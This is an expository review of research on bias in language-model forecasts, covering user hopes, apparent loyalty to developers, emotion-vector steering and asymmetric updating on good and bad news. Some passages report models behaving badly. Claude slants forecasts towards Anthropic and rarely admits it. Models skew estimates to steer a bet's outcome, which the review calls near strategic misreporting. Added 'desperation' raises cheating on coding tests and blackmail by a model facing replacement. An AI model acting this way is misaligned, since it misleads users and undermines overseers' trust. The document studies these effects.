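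Powdthavee also had 1,201 people act as advisers. They recommended the frauds 13.3 per cent of the time to neutral investors and 14.1 per cent of the time to enthusiastic ones, a difference well within chance. People were worse at spotting the frauds than the models, which never recommended them in their first reply. But the investor's enthusiasm didn't noticeably affect people either, so there may have been no human bias in this setting for the models to copy.

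The fraud experiment measured warnings rather than probabilities, and the frauds were fairly obvious. An investor's hopes might influence a forecast more when the business is risky but honest. Researchers could test this by having users express hope for opposite outcomes, without saying which they expect, and comparing the probabilities the model gives them. None of these experiments does this cleanly, so the effect of a user's hope on a forecast is still largely untested.

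### Forecasts that concern the model's developer

A model may also favour some outcomes without being told to. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value Leakage*, using the question about the AI bubble that Phan and colleagues later borrowed. The user always hoped the bubble would last, and only the company they invested in changed: Anthropic, Meta, Google, DeepSeek, OpenAI or xAI. The bubble's chance of bursting should not depend on where one person invests. The user's hope can't explain a difference between companies, because it was the same each time.

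The researchers collected 1,000 answers for each company and each of three wordings. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance of a burst 6.5 percentage points lower when the user named Anthropic than when the user named another company. The difference was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro put the chance 1.2 points higher when the user named Google, its own developer.

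A model might have misread the question as being about the named company's prospects, and some of the written reasoning did discuss the company's finances or strategy. Betley and colleagues therefore tried a second question. The user quoted a social media post by Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and asked how likely it was that such models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. The question was about AGI built by *any* company, but the quoted post tagged one of the six. Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 points higher when the post tagged Anthropic, and Opus 4.8 behaved similarly. Gemini's estimate was 3.9 points lower when the post tagged Google.

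Of the results here, this comes closest to showing that a model's preference affects its forecasts, because the facts stay the same while the forecast moves in the direction that suits Anthropic. But the researchers inferred the preference from that same pattern. Another possible explanation is that Claude learned more favourable facts about Anthropic than about its rivals, so the name makes it draw on good news about the industry. It would help to know whether GPT and Gemini also become more optimistic when a user mentions Anthropic. Loyalty would be more plausible if only Claude did, since a shift in all three could come from information associated with the name.

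The Claude models' training could have produced this loyalty. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, discusses the company's mission and Claude's importance to its commercial success. It also says that Claude should not favour Anthropic's interests when helping users, so the slant is probably unintended. This explanation fits Gemini's answers less well, since loyalty to Google would have pushed them in the opposite direction.

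Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest when answering the bubble question, but it rarely said the conflict affected its estimate. On the AGI question, it usually did not mention one. Betley and colleagues designed most of their tests using Claude models, so the comparison may be unfair to Claude. They also found that newer models generally showed less bias.

Other research suggests that models can favour their developers in tasks other than forecasting. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how models discussed unfavourable news about their own developers and about other companies. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 (no partiality towards the developer) to 1 (complete partiality). Such a preference could affect forecasts, but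 neither result shows that it does.

### How a preferred answer takes shape

An experiment by Betley and colleagues shows how a preference can influence an estimate step by step. They asked models to estimate quantities that nobody knows, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that, because of a bet with a friend, they would donate to a good cause if the model's estimate was above a certain number and to a bad cause otherwise. In other runs, the good cause got the donation if the estimate was below the number. The researchers set the threshold at the model's median answer without the bet, so a model with no preference between the causes should give an estimate that favors the good one half the time.

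Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on the side that helped the good cause about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58 per cent of the time. In one run, Opus 4.6's estimate of the number of giraffe spots had to be below 40 million to help the good cause. It started at 54 million, then reconsidered how many spots a giraffe has and lowered its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. During these revisions, it wrote that 48 million was its honest answer however the user framed the question.

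This looks much like the one-sided search for a justification that Kunda described in people. The changes between Opus 4.8's first estimates and its final answers are further evidence. Its final answer stayed on the good side 92 per cent of the time when its first estimate was there, but crossed from the bad side to the good side 48 per cent of the time. The model was therefore six times as likely to abandon an estimate that hurt the good cause as one that helped it.

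But unlike a forecast of a football match, which doesn't change the score, the model's answer to the bet decides where the money goes, so a model that favours the good cause has a practical reason to adjust the number. The experiment shows that models will change an estimate to bring about a result, which is closer to strategic misreporting than to expecting what one wants. The researchers also ran it without the instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its consumer app, and adding those instructions cut the bias by more than half in Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

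One variation reintroduces the user's wishes by having the estimate decide whether the user or the friend picks the charity, instead of deciding between good and bad causes. Claude models still favoured the user, though less strongly than they had favoured the good cause. Gemini barely did, and GPT-5.5 showed no preference. So Claude will sometimes skew an estimate to benefit the user, at least when the estimate itself produces the benefit.

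A preference can also affect which evidence a model presents. In a test by Betley and colleagues, a user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. When the new job was at Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 cited a well-known paper about making dull jobs more interesting in 50 per cent of its answers, compared with 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also described the paper as more favourable to leaving when the new job was at Anthropic. A forecast based on evidence selected this way could be slanted even if every cited fact were true.

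Whether models are too hopeful about AI itself is untested. Betley and colleagues changed which company the user mentioned, but a bias in favour of AI as a whole would raise the forecasts for every company equally, so their comparison would not show it. Detecting it would require comparing forecasts about AI and similarly uncertain technologies with the eventual results. Models in these experiments also don't forecast their own futures, such as how soon their developers will replace them.

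## Does an induced emotion change how a model judges risk?

Inducing fear can change how a model responds to risk. It made a small language model refuse gambles that were worth taking, and it made an image-reading model call more buildings unsafe. But these experiments measured choices and warnings rather than stated probabilities, so they don't show that fear would make a model forecast more disasters. They also don't show that anything like fear affects the forecasts models make in ordinary use.

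### Fear and anger in people

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), Johnson and Tversky had students read a short newspaper report of a tragic death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. The students gave higher estimates than people who hadn't read the report, even for causes unrelated to the story. A report of a happy event lowered the estimates by a similar amount. A story about one murder contains no information about how many people die in floods, so the readers' mood most likely changed their estimates.

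Psychologists call an emotion *incidental* when it comes from something unrelated to the judgement. Someone who fears an approaching hurricane may have good reason to give a high estimate of the damage, but it is an error to give a high estimate because of a sad story about something else.

Unpleasant emotions can affect judgements of risk in different ways. In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Lerner and Keltner reported that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, while angry people were more optimistic and took more risks. The usual explanation is that fear makes people feel uncertain and not in control, while anger makes them feel in control. Researchers can use this difference to test whether a model responds only to whether an emotion is pleasant or unpleasant. If it does, fear and anger should push its judgements in the same direction.

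The evidence in humans is mixed. *FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) cites a 2020 meta-analysis that linked fear to higher risk estimates and fewer risky choices, and a large 2026 experiment in which incidental emotions did not significantly change financial risk-taking.

Judging risk can mean stating a probability, deciding whether to gamble, or deciding whether to raise an alarm. A frightened person may refuse a bet on a coin toss even though they know the chance of heads is 50 per cent. Most research on models is about gambles and alarms.

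### Finding an emotion vector

The simplest way to induce fear in a model is to tell it to act afraid, but its answers may then show only what it has learned about how frightened people behave. The alternative is to change the model's internal activity directly.

As a model processes text, it represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, which its layers update. An emotion vector is a direction in the space of these lists. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics.

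They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity, averaging over each story from the fiftieth word fragment onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Finally, they averaged over all the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average for all 171 emotions. If $\bar{a}_e$ is the average activity for emotion $e$, then

$$v_e = \bar{a}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171}\bar{a}_k.$$

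The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short pieces of fiction. The researchers also removed the main patterns in the model's activity on emotionally neutral text, since these probably had little to do with emotion.

To steer the model, researchers add the vector to its activity while it runs. If $h$ is the activity at some point in the text and $\alpha$ is the chosen strength, the new activity is

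$$h' = h + \alpha v_e.$$

A negative $\alpha$ subtracts the emotion vector. The model's permanent settings stay the same, so the effect ends when the researchers stop applying the vector.

Sofroniew and colleagues checked that the vectors were related to emotions. The main way the vectors differed from one another correlated with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (r = 0.81), and another correlated with ratings of its intensity (r = 0.66). In one test, a user said they had taken a dose of the painkiller Tylenol, and only the size of the dose changed between prompts. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, activity along the "afraid" vector rose and activity along the "calm" vector fell.

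Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated part of the work using averaged word vectors, which represent each word by a fixed list of numbers regardless of context. These could identify the emotion in a piece of text even after every comment that named the emotion or used a synonym had been removed. An emotion vector might therefore capture the vocabulary that surrounds an emotion rather than the concept. That wouldn't easily explain the Tylenol result, and the critique does not cover steering. But it is a particular concern for research on risk, because text about fear also contains many words about danger. Adding a fear vector could make the word "dangerous" more likely without changing the model's estimate of the danger.

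### Preferences and conduct

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested whether the vectors affect preferences. They listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and had Claude choose one activity from every possible pair. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating that chess players get from their wins and losses. Being trusted scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping with the fraud scored 583.

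The researchers then steered the model while it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised those activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its contests against a rival would win about 77 per cent after the rise and about 15 per cent after the fall.

The change in the model's preferences may not come from a mood, because the researchers added the vector only at the words describing an activity. This may have made the activity itself seem more blissful or more hostile, which would be a good reason to choose or avoid it. The human experiments on incidental emotion instead changed the person's mood and left the thing to be judged alone.

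Steering also changed the model's behaviour. In one set of tests, Claude had to write code to meet requirements that no honest solution could satisfy. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70 per cent of the time when they added it. The added desperation sometimes left no visible trace in the model's written reasoning, so reading it would not reliably reveal an emotional influence. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, reports a similar effect on blackmail. Without steering, an early version of the model, playing an email assistant that was about to be replaced, blackmailed an executive in 22 per cent of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector raised that rate.

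In one example that comes closer to a judgement about the future, a user claimed that their paintings predicted real events, including a flood. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and proposed a test. With the "loving" vector added, it encouraged the user to think of the paintings as a gift. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" also made the model more likely to go along with users' mistaken claims in general. But the study measured preferences and conduct, not forecasts. Claude didn't give a probability that the paintings were prophetic, so steering may have changed only its willingness to contradict the user.

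The vectors come largely from pretraining, but post-training changed how active they were. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and final versions of the model just before each began its reply. Post-training increased activity along "brooding", "reflective", "gloomy" and "sad", and reduced it along "playful", "exuberant", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult questions (r = 0.90). The researchers suggest that post-training steered the model away from both flattery and hostility.

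If gloom made a model's forecasts more pessimistic, post-training would have made Claude a more pessimistic forecaster. This is untested, and a model could easily sound gloomy and still give accurate probabilities, just as a doctor can break bad news solemnly without overestimating the risk.

### Gambling with induced fear

Early attempts to induce emotions used prompts. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues had models such as GPT-4 read a text about something that causes anxiety, then answer a psychiatric questionnaire and a test of social stereotypes. In one question, a grandfather and grandson are booking a taxi, and the model has to say which of them is uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

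Compared with no text, the anxious texts raised the models' anxiety scores and led to more stereotyped answers, but neutral texts increased the stereotyped answers by about as much. Texts that produced higher anxiety scores were also associated with slightly more bias. The models are long out of date and the test didn't involve estimating risk, but the result shows why a control matters, because without the neutral texts the whole increase would have looked like an effect of anxiety.

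Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared prompting with steering in gambles with known odds. Most of their main results come from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. For prompting, they told the model to pretend to be a person feeling fear and listed typical thoughts, such as expecting the worst. For steering, they added a fear vector derived from text labelled by emotion.

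The model chose between a certain sum and a gamble, such as $20 for certain or a 40 per cent chance of $55. The gamble's *expected value*, its average payout over many plays, is 0.40 × $55 = $22, so someone who wanted to maximise their average winnings would take it. Qwen3 followed this rule almost exactly when no emotion was induced and reasoning was switched on, which meant it worked through the problem in writing before answering. It switched to the gamble at about the point where the gamble's expected value exceeded the certain sum.

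When prompted to be fearful, the model almost stopped gambling, however good the odds. Prompting it to be angry made it gamble more, even when the gamble was worth less than the certain sum. Steering the model toward fear also made it more cautious, but it still gambled more often as the gamble improved, which is closer to how frightened people behave.

The effects of prompted fear and anger match the human pattern, but the model could have produced them by recalling that pattern. In one example of its reasoning under prompted fear, the model wrote that the user wanted it to pretend to be afraid, and inferred that a frightened person would want security. This is role-play, like the answers models gave when playing a hopeful sports fan.

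Steering produced a different kind of reasoning. In one example from the larger Qwen3-8B, the text included "I'm shaking" and "Wait, no, that's not right". But it also showed confusion about the question, returning repeatedly to whether the task was to pick the better option or the worse one. Some of the apparent fear could therefore be a loss of comprehension, especially under strong steering.

### Does fear change the probability or the choice?

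Tak and colleagues also fitted a formula for *probability weighting*, which describes how much influence a stated probability has on a choice. Psychologists use it because people often behave as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. The formula is

$$w(p) = \exp\left[-\beta(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\right],$$

where $p$ is the stated probability and $w(p)$ is the weight it gets. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the steering strength above.) When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the weight equals the probability. When $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, the weight is $p^2$, so a 50 per cent chance counts as 25 per cent and an 80 per cent chance as 64 per cent. An $\alpha$ below 1 produces the typical human pattern of overweighting small chances and underweighting large ones.

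Without an induced emotion, Qwen3's weights were close to the stated probabilities. Under prompted fear, it gave little weight even to high probabilities. Under steered fear, it gave less weight to small and moderate probabilities, but its weights for large ones stayed close to normal.

Fear may have distorted the model's view of the odds, but the researchers inferred the weights from its choices, and another cause could produce the same choices. Suppose a model values a 50 per cent chance of $100 the same as a certain $25. It might give the 50 per cent chance a weight of 25 per cent, or it might weight the chance correctly but get less value from each extra dollar, so that $100 is worth twice as much to it as $25. Half the value of $100 then equals the value of $25, so the model makes the same choice.

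Economists describe the value of money with a second formula, $u(x) = x^{\rho}$, in which a $\rho$ below 1 means that extra dollars are worth less and less. If $S$ is the certain sum that the model finds as attractive as a gamble for a prize $G$, then $S^{\rho} = w(p)\,G^{\rho}$, and therefore

$$\frac{S}{G} = w(p)^{1/\rho} = \exp\left[-\frac{\beta}{\rho}(-\ln p)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The result depends only on the ratio of $\beta$ to $\rho$, so doubling $\beta$ has the same effect as halving $\rho$. These sums alone therefore can't show whether fear changed the weight of the probability or the value of the money. Tak and colleagues report that fear changed both, but their two findings may describe the same caution in different ways. A simpler way to find out whether fear changed the model's view of the odds would be to ask it for a probability when the prompt doesn't supply one.

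Results from other gambles also suggest that fear makes the model more cautious rather than making it misjudge the odds. Each bet was a coin toss that could win or lose money, with a known chance of one half. Prompted fear made the model reject every bet, while steered fear made it risk a loss only if the possible gain reached a certain minimum.

When models reasoned in writing, they followed basic rules of rational choice more closely, such as preferring A to C if they preferred A to B and B to C, but induced emotions also changed their choices more reliably. Without written reasoning, they often broke these rules and responded weakly to the value of a gamble. Tak and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model rationalise the emotion. Another, simpler cause may be that a model which hardly responds to the odds has no consistent attitude to risk for fear to change.

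The results varied between models and did not always match human behaviour. Sadness tends to make people more willing to bet on unknown odds. Steered sadness did the same for Qwen3-4B, but prompted sadness slightly increased its preference for known odds. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability in games about cooperation, bargaining and bidding, where steering changed the models' choices, sometimes in the opposite direction from people's.

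Lin and colleagues also tested whether steered models would name the intended emotion. They steered several Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time, covering 88 layers in total, and asked each model to pick its current emotion from seven options. At low and moderate strengths, steering toward fear never made "fear" the top answer in any layer. Even at the most effective strength, it did so in only 7 of the 88 layers, compared with 29 each for anger and happiness. Models may be bad at reporting such states, which would fit with the hidden desperation in Claude, or the fear vector may have induced something other than fear. A change in the models' choices can't show which explanation is right.

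### Seeing more danger, or needing less evidence

If fear makes a model label more situations dangerous, the model may have become better at distinguishing dangerous situations from safe ones, or it may need less evidence to call something dangerous. *Signal detection theory*, a method from the study of perception, measures these two effects separately.

Suppose an inspector has to say which buildings are unsafe. The *hit rate* $H$ is the share of unsafe buildings that she flags, and the *false-alarm rate* $F$ is the share of safe buildings that she flags by mistake. Imagine that each building gives her some impression of danger, and that the impressions form one bell curve for unsafe buildings and another, further down the scale, for safe ones. She flags every building whose impression exceeds some threshold. Her *sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the two curves, and her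 *criterion*, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so $z(0.50)$ is 0 and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. A high criterion means the inspector needs a lot of evidence before she flags a building, and a negative one means she flags buildings readily.

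Suppose she first flags 84 per cent of unsafe buildings and 16 per cent of safe ones. Her sensitivity is 0.99 − (−0.99), or about 1.99, and her criterion is 0. Then something frightens her, and she flags 93 per cent of unsafe buildings and 31 per cent of safe ones. Her sensitivity is now 1.48 − (−0.50), or about 1.97, which is almost unchanged, but her criterion has fallen to −0.49. She catches more unsafe buildings only because she flags more buildings overall, both safe and unsafe.

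Zhou used this method to study the effect of fear on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that processes text and images. The model was given photographs of buildings after earthquakes and classified each as safe, restricted or unsafe. Without induced fear, it identified only 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings and classified none of the other 28 as unsafe.

Zhou derived the fear vector from a separate collection of photographs by comparing the model's activity for frightening and neutral scenes. Zhou first removed pictures of rubble, earthquakes and other disasters, because otherwise the vector might have represented damaged buildings rather than fear. The table shows the results of adding the vector, subtracting it, or adding a random vector of the same size.

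| Condition | Unsafe buildings flagged (of 37) | Other buildings flagged (of 28) | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | +1.35 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 | −0.11 | +2.17 |
| Random vector added | 12 | 2 | 0.92 | +0.90 |

Fear made the model much more likely to call a building unsafe, but no better at identifying which buildings were unsafe. A happiness vector of comparable strength had almost no effect on the number of unsafe buildings flagged, so the result wasn't due to emotional content in general.

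The apparent fall in sensitivity is less certain than the change in criterion. The unsteered model raised no false alarms, and the formula doesn't work when a rate is zero, so Zhou used a standard correction that adds half a case to each count. If the model had raised one false alarm, its sensitivity under the same calculation would have been 1.03, the same as with fear. Its criterion would still have been +1.11, far above the −0.16 with fear.

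Fear also brought the model's overall rate of alarms closer to the true rate. The model called 38 buildings unsafe when 37 were, though ten of those 38 were safe. An emotion that pushes judgements in one direction can reduce an existing bias in the other. The same push would have increased the bias of a model that was already too quick to raise alarms.

The most relevant result for forecasting is that fear changed the evidence the model recorded but hardly changed what it concluded from that evidence. Bar-Hillel and Budescu suggested much the same about human desires. The model first described the photographs, then used its description, similar past cases and safety rules to reach a verdict. Steering only the first stage produced 94 per cent of the increase in hits. When Zhou kept the description fixed and steered only the second stage, the model flagged just one more unsafe building.

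It is unclear how the description changed. Adding and subtracting fear both raised the average severity of the damage described, although they had opposite effects on the verdicts. This is hard to explain if fear simply makes the model describe more damage. The test also included only 65 buildings and one model. Zhou couldn't compare fear with sadness, because every strength of sadness steering tested made the model unusable on the original emotion task. The effect may therefore not be specific to fear, and unpleasant emotions in general may produce it.

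Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, steered image-reading models towards different emotions as they processed images of faces. When the models had to choose between "safe" and "dangerous", fear and anger moved the answer towards "dangerous", and happiness moved it towards "safe". The anger result seems at first to contradict Lerner and Keltner's finding that anger made people more optimistic about risk.

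But the researchers added the vectors to the model's representation of the picture, which changed the emotion the model detected in the face. Lerner and Keltner studied anger in the person making the judgement, not anger in a stranger's face, which is a sign of danger. The model may therefore have correctly judged an angry-looking person to be more dangerous. The vocabulary problem also applies, since a fear vector could directly make the model more likely to output the word "dangerous". Replacing the two words with neutral labels, as Huang did for "yes" and "no", would help rule that out.

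### From induced emotion to ordinary forecasts

Steering shows that emotion-related activity can change a model's behaviour, but not how often this happens without steering. Sofroniew and colleagues changed Claude's preferences with vectors half as large as the model's typical activity, which is a big disturbance. Zhou used a more realistic amount, half the difference between the model's activity for a frightening photograph and for a neutral one. But Zhou added it throughout the prompt and the answer, whereas an alarming sentence in an ordinary prompt might affect only part of the text.

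Measuring the emotion vectors without steering also doesn't show whether an emotion changed the model's risk estimate. Claude's "afraid" vector became more active as the dose of Tylenol rose, but the danger also rose, and a good forecaster would have given a higher estimate too. If fear-related activity and high risk estimates occur together, the activity may have raised the estimates, or the facts may have raised both.

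An emotion carried over from something irrelevant would distort a forecast in the way Johnson and Tversky described. Claude does carry some emotional context forward. Sofroniew and colleagues gave it two descriptions of the same anniversary party, one from a user whose marriage was going well and one from a user whose marriage had been hard. The model's later layers still reflected the difference while it read identical words about the party. Carrying that context forward isn't an error, because the state of a marriage is relevant to advice about an anniversary. The emotion vectors also mostly track the emotion that matters for the next few words, and there is no sign that they act like a lasting mood.

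None of these studies repeated Johnson and Tversky's experiment on models, so it remains unknown whether a sad story at the start of a conversation would change a model's estimate of how many people die in floods. To test this directly, researchers could have each model read either a tragic story or a neutral one of the same length, then estimate how often people die from causes unrelated to the story. They could then check the estimates against official statistics.

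## Do models give good and bad news equal weight?

Some models react more strongly to good news than to bad, or the reverse, but no study has shown that hope or fear is the reason. In gambling games, early chat models seemed to learn more from wins than from losses, though the method used can show a bias in a learner that has none. In a 2026 study of hospital patients, one small model changed its forecasts more when patients got worse than when they got better, but the bad news may have been stronger evidence.

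### What equal weight means

A forecaster who gives good and bad news equal weight will often change a forecast by unequal amounts. The reason lies in Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}.$$

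Here $H$ is the outcome and $E$ is the evidence. The last fraction, called the *likelihood ratio*, measures the strength of the evidence. If a clear scan is three times as common among patients who recover as among those who don't, its likelihood ratio is 3.

Suppose a doctor gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of recovery, which is odds of 4 to 1. A clear scan triples the odds to 12 to 1, raising the forecast by 12 percentage points to 92 per cent. An equally strong bad scan divides the odds by three, giving 4 to 3, and lowers the forecast by 23 points to 57 per cent. A researcher who compared only the percentage points would wrongly conclude that the doctor gave more weight to bad news. If the doctor had started at 20 per cent, the same two scans would have raised the forecast by 23 points or lowered it by 12.

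The logarithm of the odds avoids this problem, because evidence of equal strength always moves it by the same distance. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* to study how models judge biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain cancer cell. The models, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, saw up to sixteen earlier results one at a time and gave a new probability after each. On average they raised their probabilities after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones, but they tended to change them too much. When a model tripled its odds, the hypothesis turned out to be true less often than the new odds implied. A gene's response is neither good nor bad news, so the study did not test whether models give the two equal weight. The same method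 would work for that test, because it uses real outcomes to measure the strength of the evidence.

### The dispute about people

Much of the evidence that people favour good news comes from one kind of experiment. Participants estimate their chances of 80 unpleasant events, learn how common each event is, and then estimate again. An event that is rarer than they thought counts as good news. Sharot, Korn and Dolan used this task and found that most people revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news.

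Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the task can produce this result by itself. One difficulty is that the task can count good news as bad. Suppose a woman puts her own chance of being robbed at 10 per cent, because she lives somewhere safe, and the average person's at 40. She then learns that the average is 30. This is better than she thought, but the experiment counts it as bad news because 30 is higher than 10. If she sensibly keeps her own estimate at 10, she seems to be ignoring bad news. In five experiments, Shah and colleagues found no optimistic updating.

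Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied that few answers are misclassified in this way, and that the bias remained in two studies that corrected for it. They also faulted their critics' experiments because most of the events that Shah and colleagues used were uncommon, which leaves more room to overestimate them than to underestimate them. Garrett and Sharot simulated participants who guessed at random and then moved a random distance towards the true figure. With the critics' lists of events, these unbiased participants seemed to favour good news about unpleasant events and bad news about pleasant ones in all 1,000 simulated experiments. With lists of events whose likelihoods centred on 50 per cent, a significant difference appeared in only 5 per cent of the experiments, about the rate expected by chance.

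They then ran a new experiment with balanced lists, in which 142 people estimated their chances of everyday events in the coming month, such as an argument with a relative. For unpleasant events, people moved their estimates 10.7 percentage points towards the true figure after good news and 6.6 after bad. For pleasant events, the figures were 8.7 and 7.8. This is evidence for the bias, but the difference for pleasant events is small, and the researchers measured changes in percentage points rather than odds. They had also excluded 56 of the 200 recruits because their answers suggested depression, so the sample was probably more cheerful than the public.

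Burton and colleagues reported the same asymmetry for neutral events, which would mean that it has nothing to do with hope, but Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, could not reproduce their result. Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026), in *Belief Bias Identification*, had people guess the share of red balls in an urn from a series of draws. Fewer of them seemed to favour the news they wanted once the analysis allowed for a tendency to read too much into streaks. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* finds that people commonly update their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, whereas the models that Igoe and colleagues tested updated too much. If models do favour good news, it is therefore far from certain that this bias came from people.

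### Wins and losses at the slot machine

The first studies of good and bad news in language models used gambling games. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, told Claude v1.3, a model from 2023, that it was visiting four casinos. Each casino had two slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. On each of 96 visits, Claude chose a machine and saw the result.

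The researchers never asked Claude what it expected to win. They worked this out from its choices, using a formula with two *learning rates*:

$$V_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} V + \alpha^{+}(r - V) & \text{if } r > V,\\ V + \alpha^{-}(r - V) & \text{if } r < V. \end{cases}$$

After each result, the player moves its expected payout from a machine closer to the actual payout. The learning rate is the share of the gap that it closes. The rates that best fitted Claude's choices were 0.87 for results better than expected and 0.10 for results worse than expected. If a player with these rates expects 25 cents and wins 50, its expectation rises to about 47 cents. If it wins nothing, its expectation falls to 22.5 cents.

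Two variations of the game suggest that Claude was favouring results that confirmed its own choices, rather than good news as such. When the prompt also showed what the other machine would have paid, Claude learned more from that machine's disappointing results than from its good ones. When the prompt said that someone else had played, it learned equally from good and bad surprises. People had behaved similarly in earlier experiments. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) used the game without these variations and reported a strong optimism bias in six of seven well-known models of the time.

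Schubert and colleagues argue that the asymmetry was rational in these games. They trained small neural networks to win as much as possible, and the networks beat both Claude and human players and showed the same asymmetry. It might help by keeping a player from abandoning a good machine after one unlucky result.

However, there may have been no asymmetry. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, notes that a player who follows Bayes' rule learns less from each new result as results accumulate. If such a player starts with no idea how often a machine pays, their estimate moves a third of the way towards the first result, a quarter of the way towards the second and a fifth of the way towards the third, whether each is a win or a loss. The formula above assumes constant learning rates, so when Godara fitted it to this unbiased player's choices, it showed a bias towards good surprises. A player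 whose learning slows down and a player who learns little from losses both switch machines less often, so their choices look alike.

The networks that Schubert and colleagues trained probably came close to following Bayes' rule, so the formula may have made them look biased when they weren't. At least some of Claude's apparent bias could also come from the formula. Asking a model directly for its probabilities avoids this problem, because the researcher no longer has to infer them from its choices.

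### Patients who get worse or better

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later went on a ventilator. At several points in each patient's stay, a model estimated the probability that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours.

To compare good and bad news, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, its earlier estimate and a set of invented new readings. They did this at 4,545 points in the patients' stays. In the strongest bad news, the patient took 14 more breaths a minute, had a blood oxygen level 7 percentage points lower and needed 4 more litres of oxygen a minute. The good news changed the same readings by the same amounts in the other direction.

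| Strength of the news | Average rise after bad news | Average fall after good news | Difference | Difference adjusted for room on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 16.4 | 11.7 | 4.8 | −0.030 |
| Moderate | 30.9 | 18.7 | 12.1 | +0.061 |
| Strong | 45.2 | 25.6 | 19.7 | +0.158 |

The first three columns of figures are in percentage points. For the last column, Zeng and Zhang divided each rise by the most the earlier estimate could have risen and each fall by the most it could have fallen, then subtracted one result from the other. Moderate and strong bad news still had more effect than good news, but subtle good news had more effect than subtle bad news. When the prompt said there were no new readings, the estimates didn't change, so the model was not simply drifting upwards.

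But the adjustment can make an unbiased doctor look biased. The unbiased doctor who started at 80 per cent moved 62 per cent of the way to 100 when revising upwards and 29 per cent of the way to zero when revising downwards. This gives a score of +0.33, twice the study's figure for strong evidence. Starting from 20 per cent, the same doctor would score −0.33.

Odds would be a fairer measure, and a rough calculation suggests that the asymmetry would remain. The averages in the table are roughly consistent with a typical starting estimate of 41 per cent. From there, strong bad news would have multiplied the odds by about nine, while strong good news would have divided them by about four. These figures are only a guide because the starting estimates varied between patients.

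A more serious doubt is that the good news may not have been as strong as the bad, because equal changes in a reading are not always equal evidence. For someone taking a normal 18 breaths a minute, a rise of 14 would mean severe distress, but a fall of 14 would also be an emergency. Zeng and Zhang kept the invented readings within physiological limits, so patients who were already close to normal could get much worse but only a little better. This would explain why the asymmetry was largest, at +0.324, among the patients whom the model had rated at lowest risk, compared with between +0.036 and +0.067 in the other three groups.

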